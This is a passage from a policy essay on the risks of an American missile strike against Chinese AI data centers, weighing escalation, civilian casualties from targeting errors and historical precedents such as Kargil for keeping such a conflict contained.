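An exercise could reveal problems that the compute-denial model leaves out, such as how China would respond after the first night. But news of an exercise could also alarm China. The Chinese news site Guancha ran a headline calling Stokes's proposal extremely reckless, and complained that the proposal used a hypothetical technology to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. A think tank report is much less threatening than the questions Soviet officials asked in 1969, but Chinese leaders might find an official American exercise harder to dismiss.

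### What would make containment easier

A strike on a remote data center at night might kill very few people, which would make it easier for the attacked country to hold back. But planners should be careful about assuming a low death toll. In late February 2026, an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note and its computer systems did not share information properly.

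The chance of such a mistake grows with the number of targets. If each target carried a 2 percent chance of a serious error, a figure invented for illustration, an attacker that hit 40 sites would have about a 55 percent chance of making at least one. A low death toll makes a small strike easier to contain, but judging by the model, an attacker would need a larger campaign, in which the toll might not stay low.

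It could also matter whether the two countries were already at war. Delaney thinks attacks on American data centers would seem less outlandish if fighting had begun over Taiwan. The victim might then treat the loss as one more attack among many, as Russia seemed to do in October 2026. But if the fighting had stayed around Taiwan until then, a strike on the mainland of either country would widen the war.

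The clearest advantage is that the attacker would not occupy any territory. At Kargil, Indian soldiers had to climb under fire to recover their posts, and the war could not end until the Pakistanis had gone. After a missile strike, the attacker would have no troops to withdraw and could stop at once. But it would also have little to give back. Pakistan could return a captured pilot in 2019, and Russia could begin easing its trade bans on Turkey in 2016, but the attacker could not return a destroyed data center. It would have to offer something else, such as limiting its own AI projects and letting the victim inspect them.
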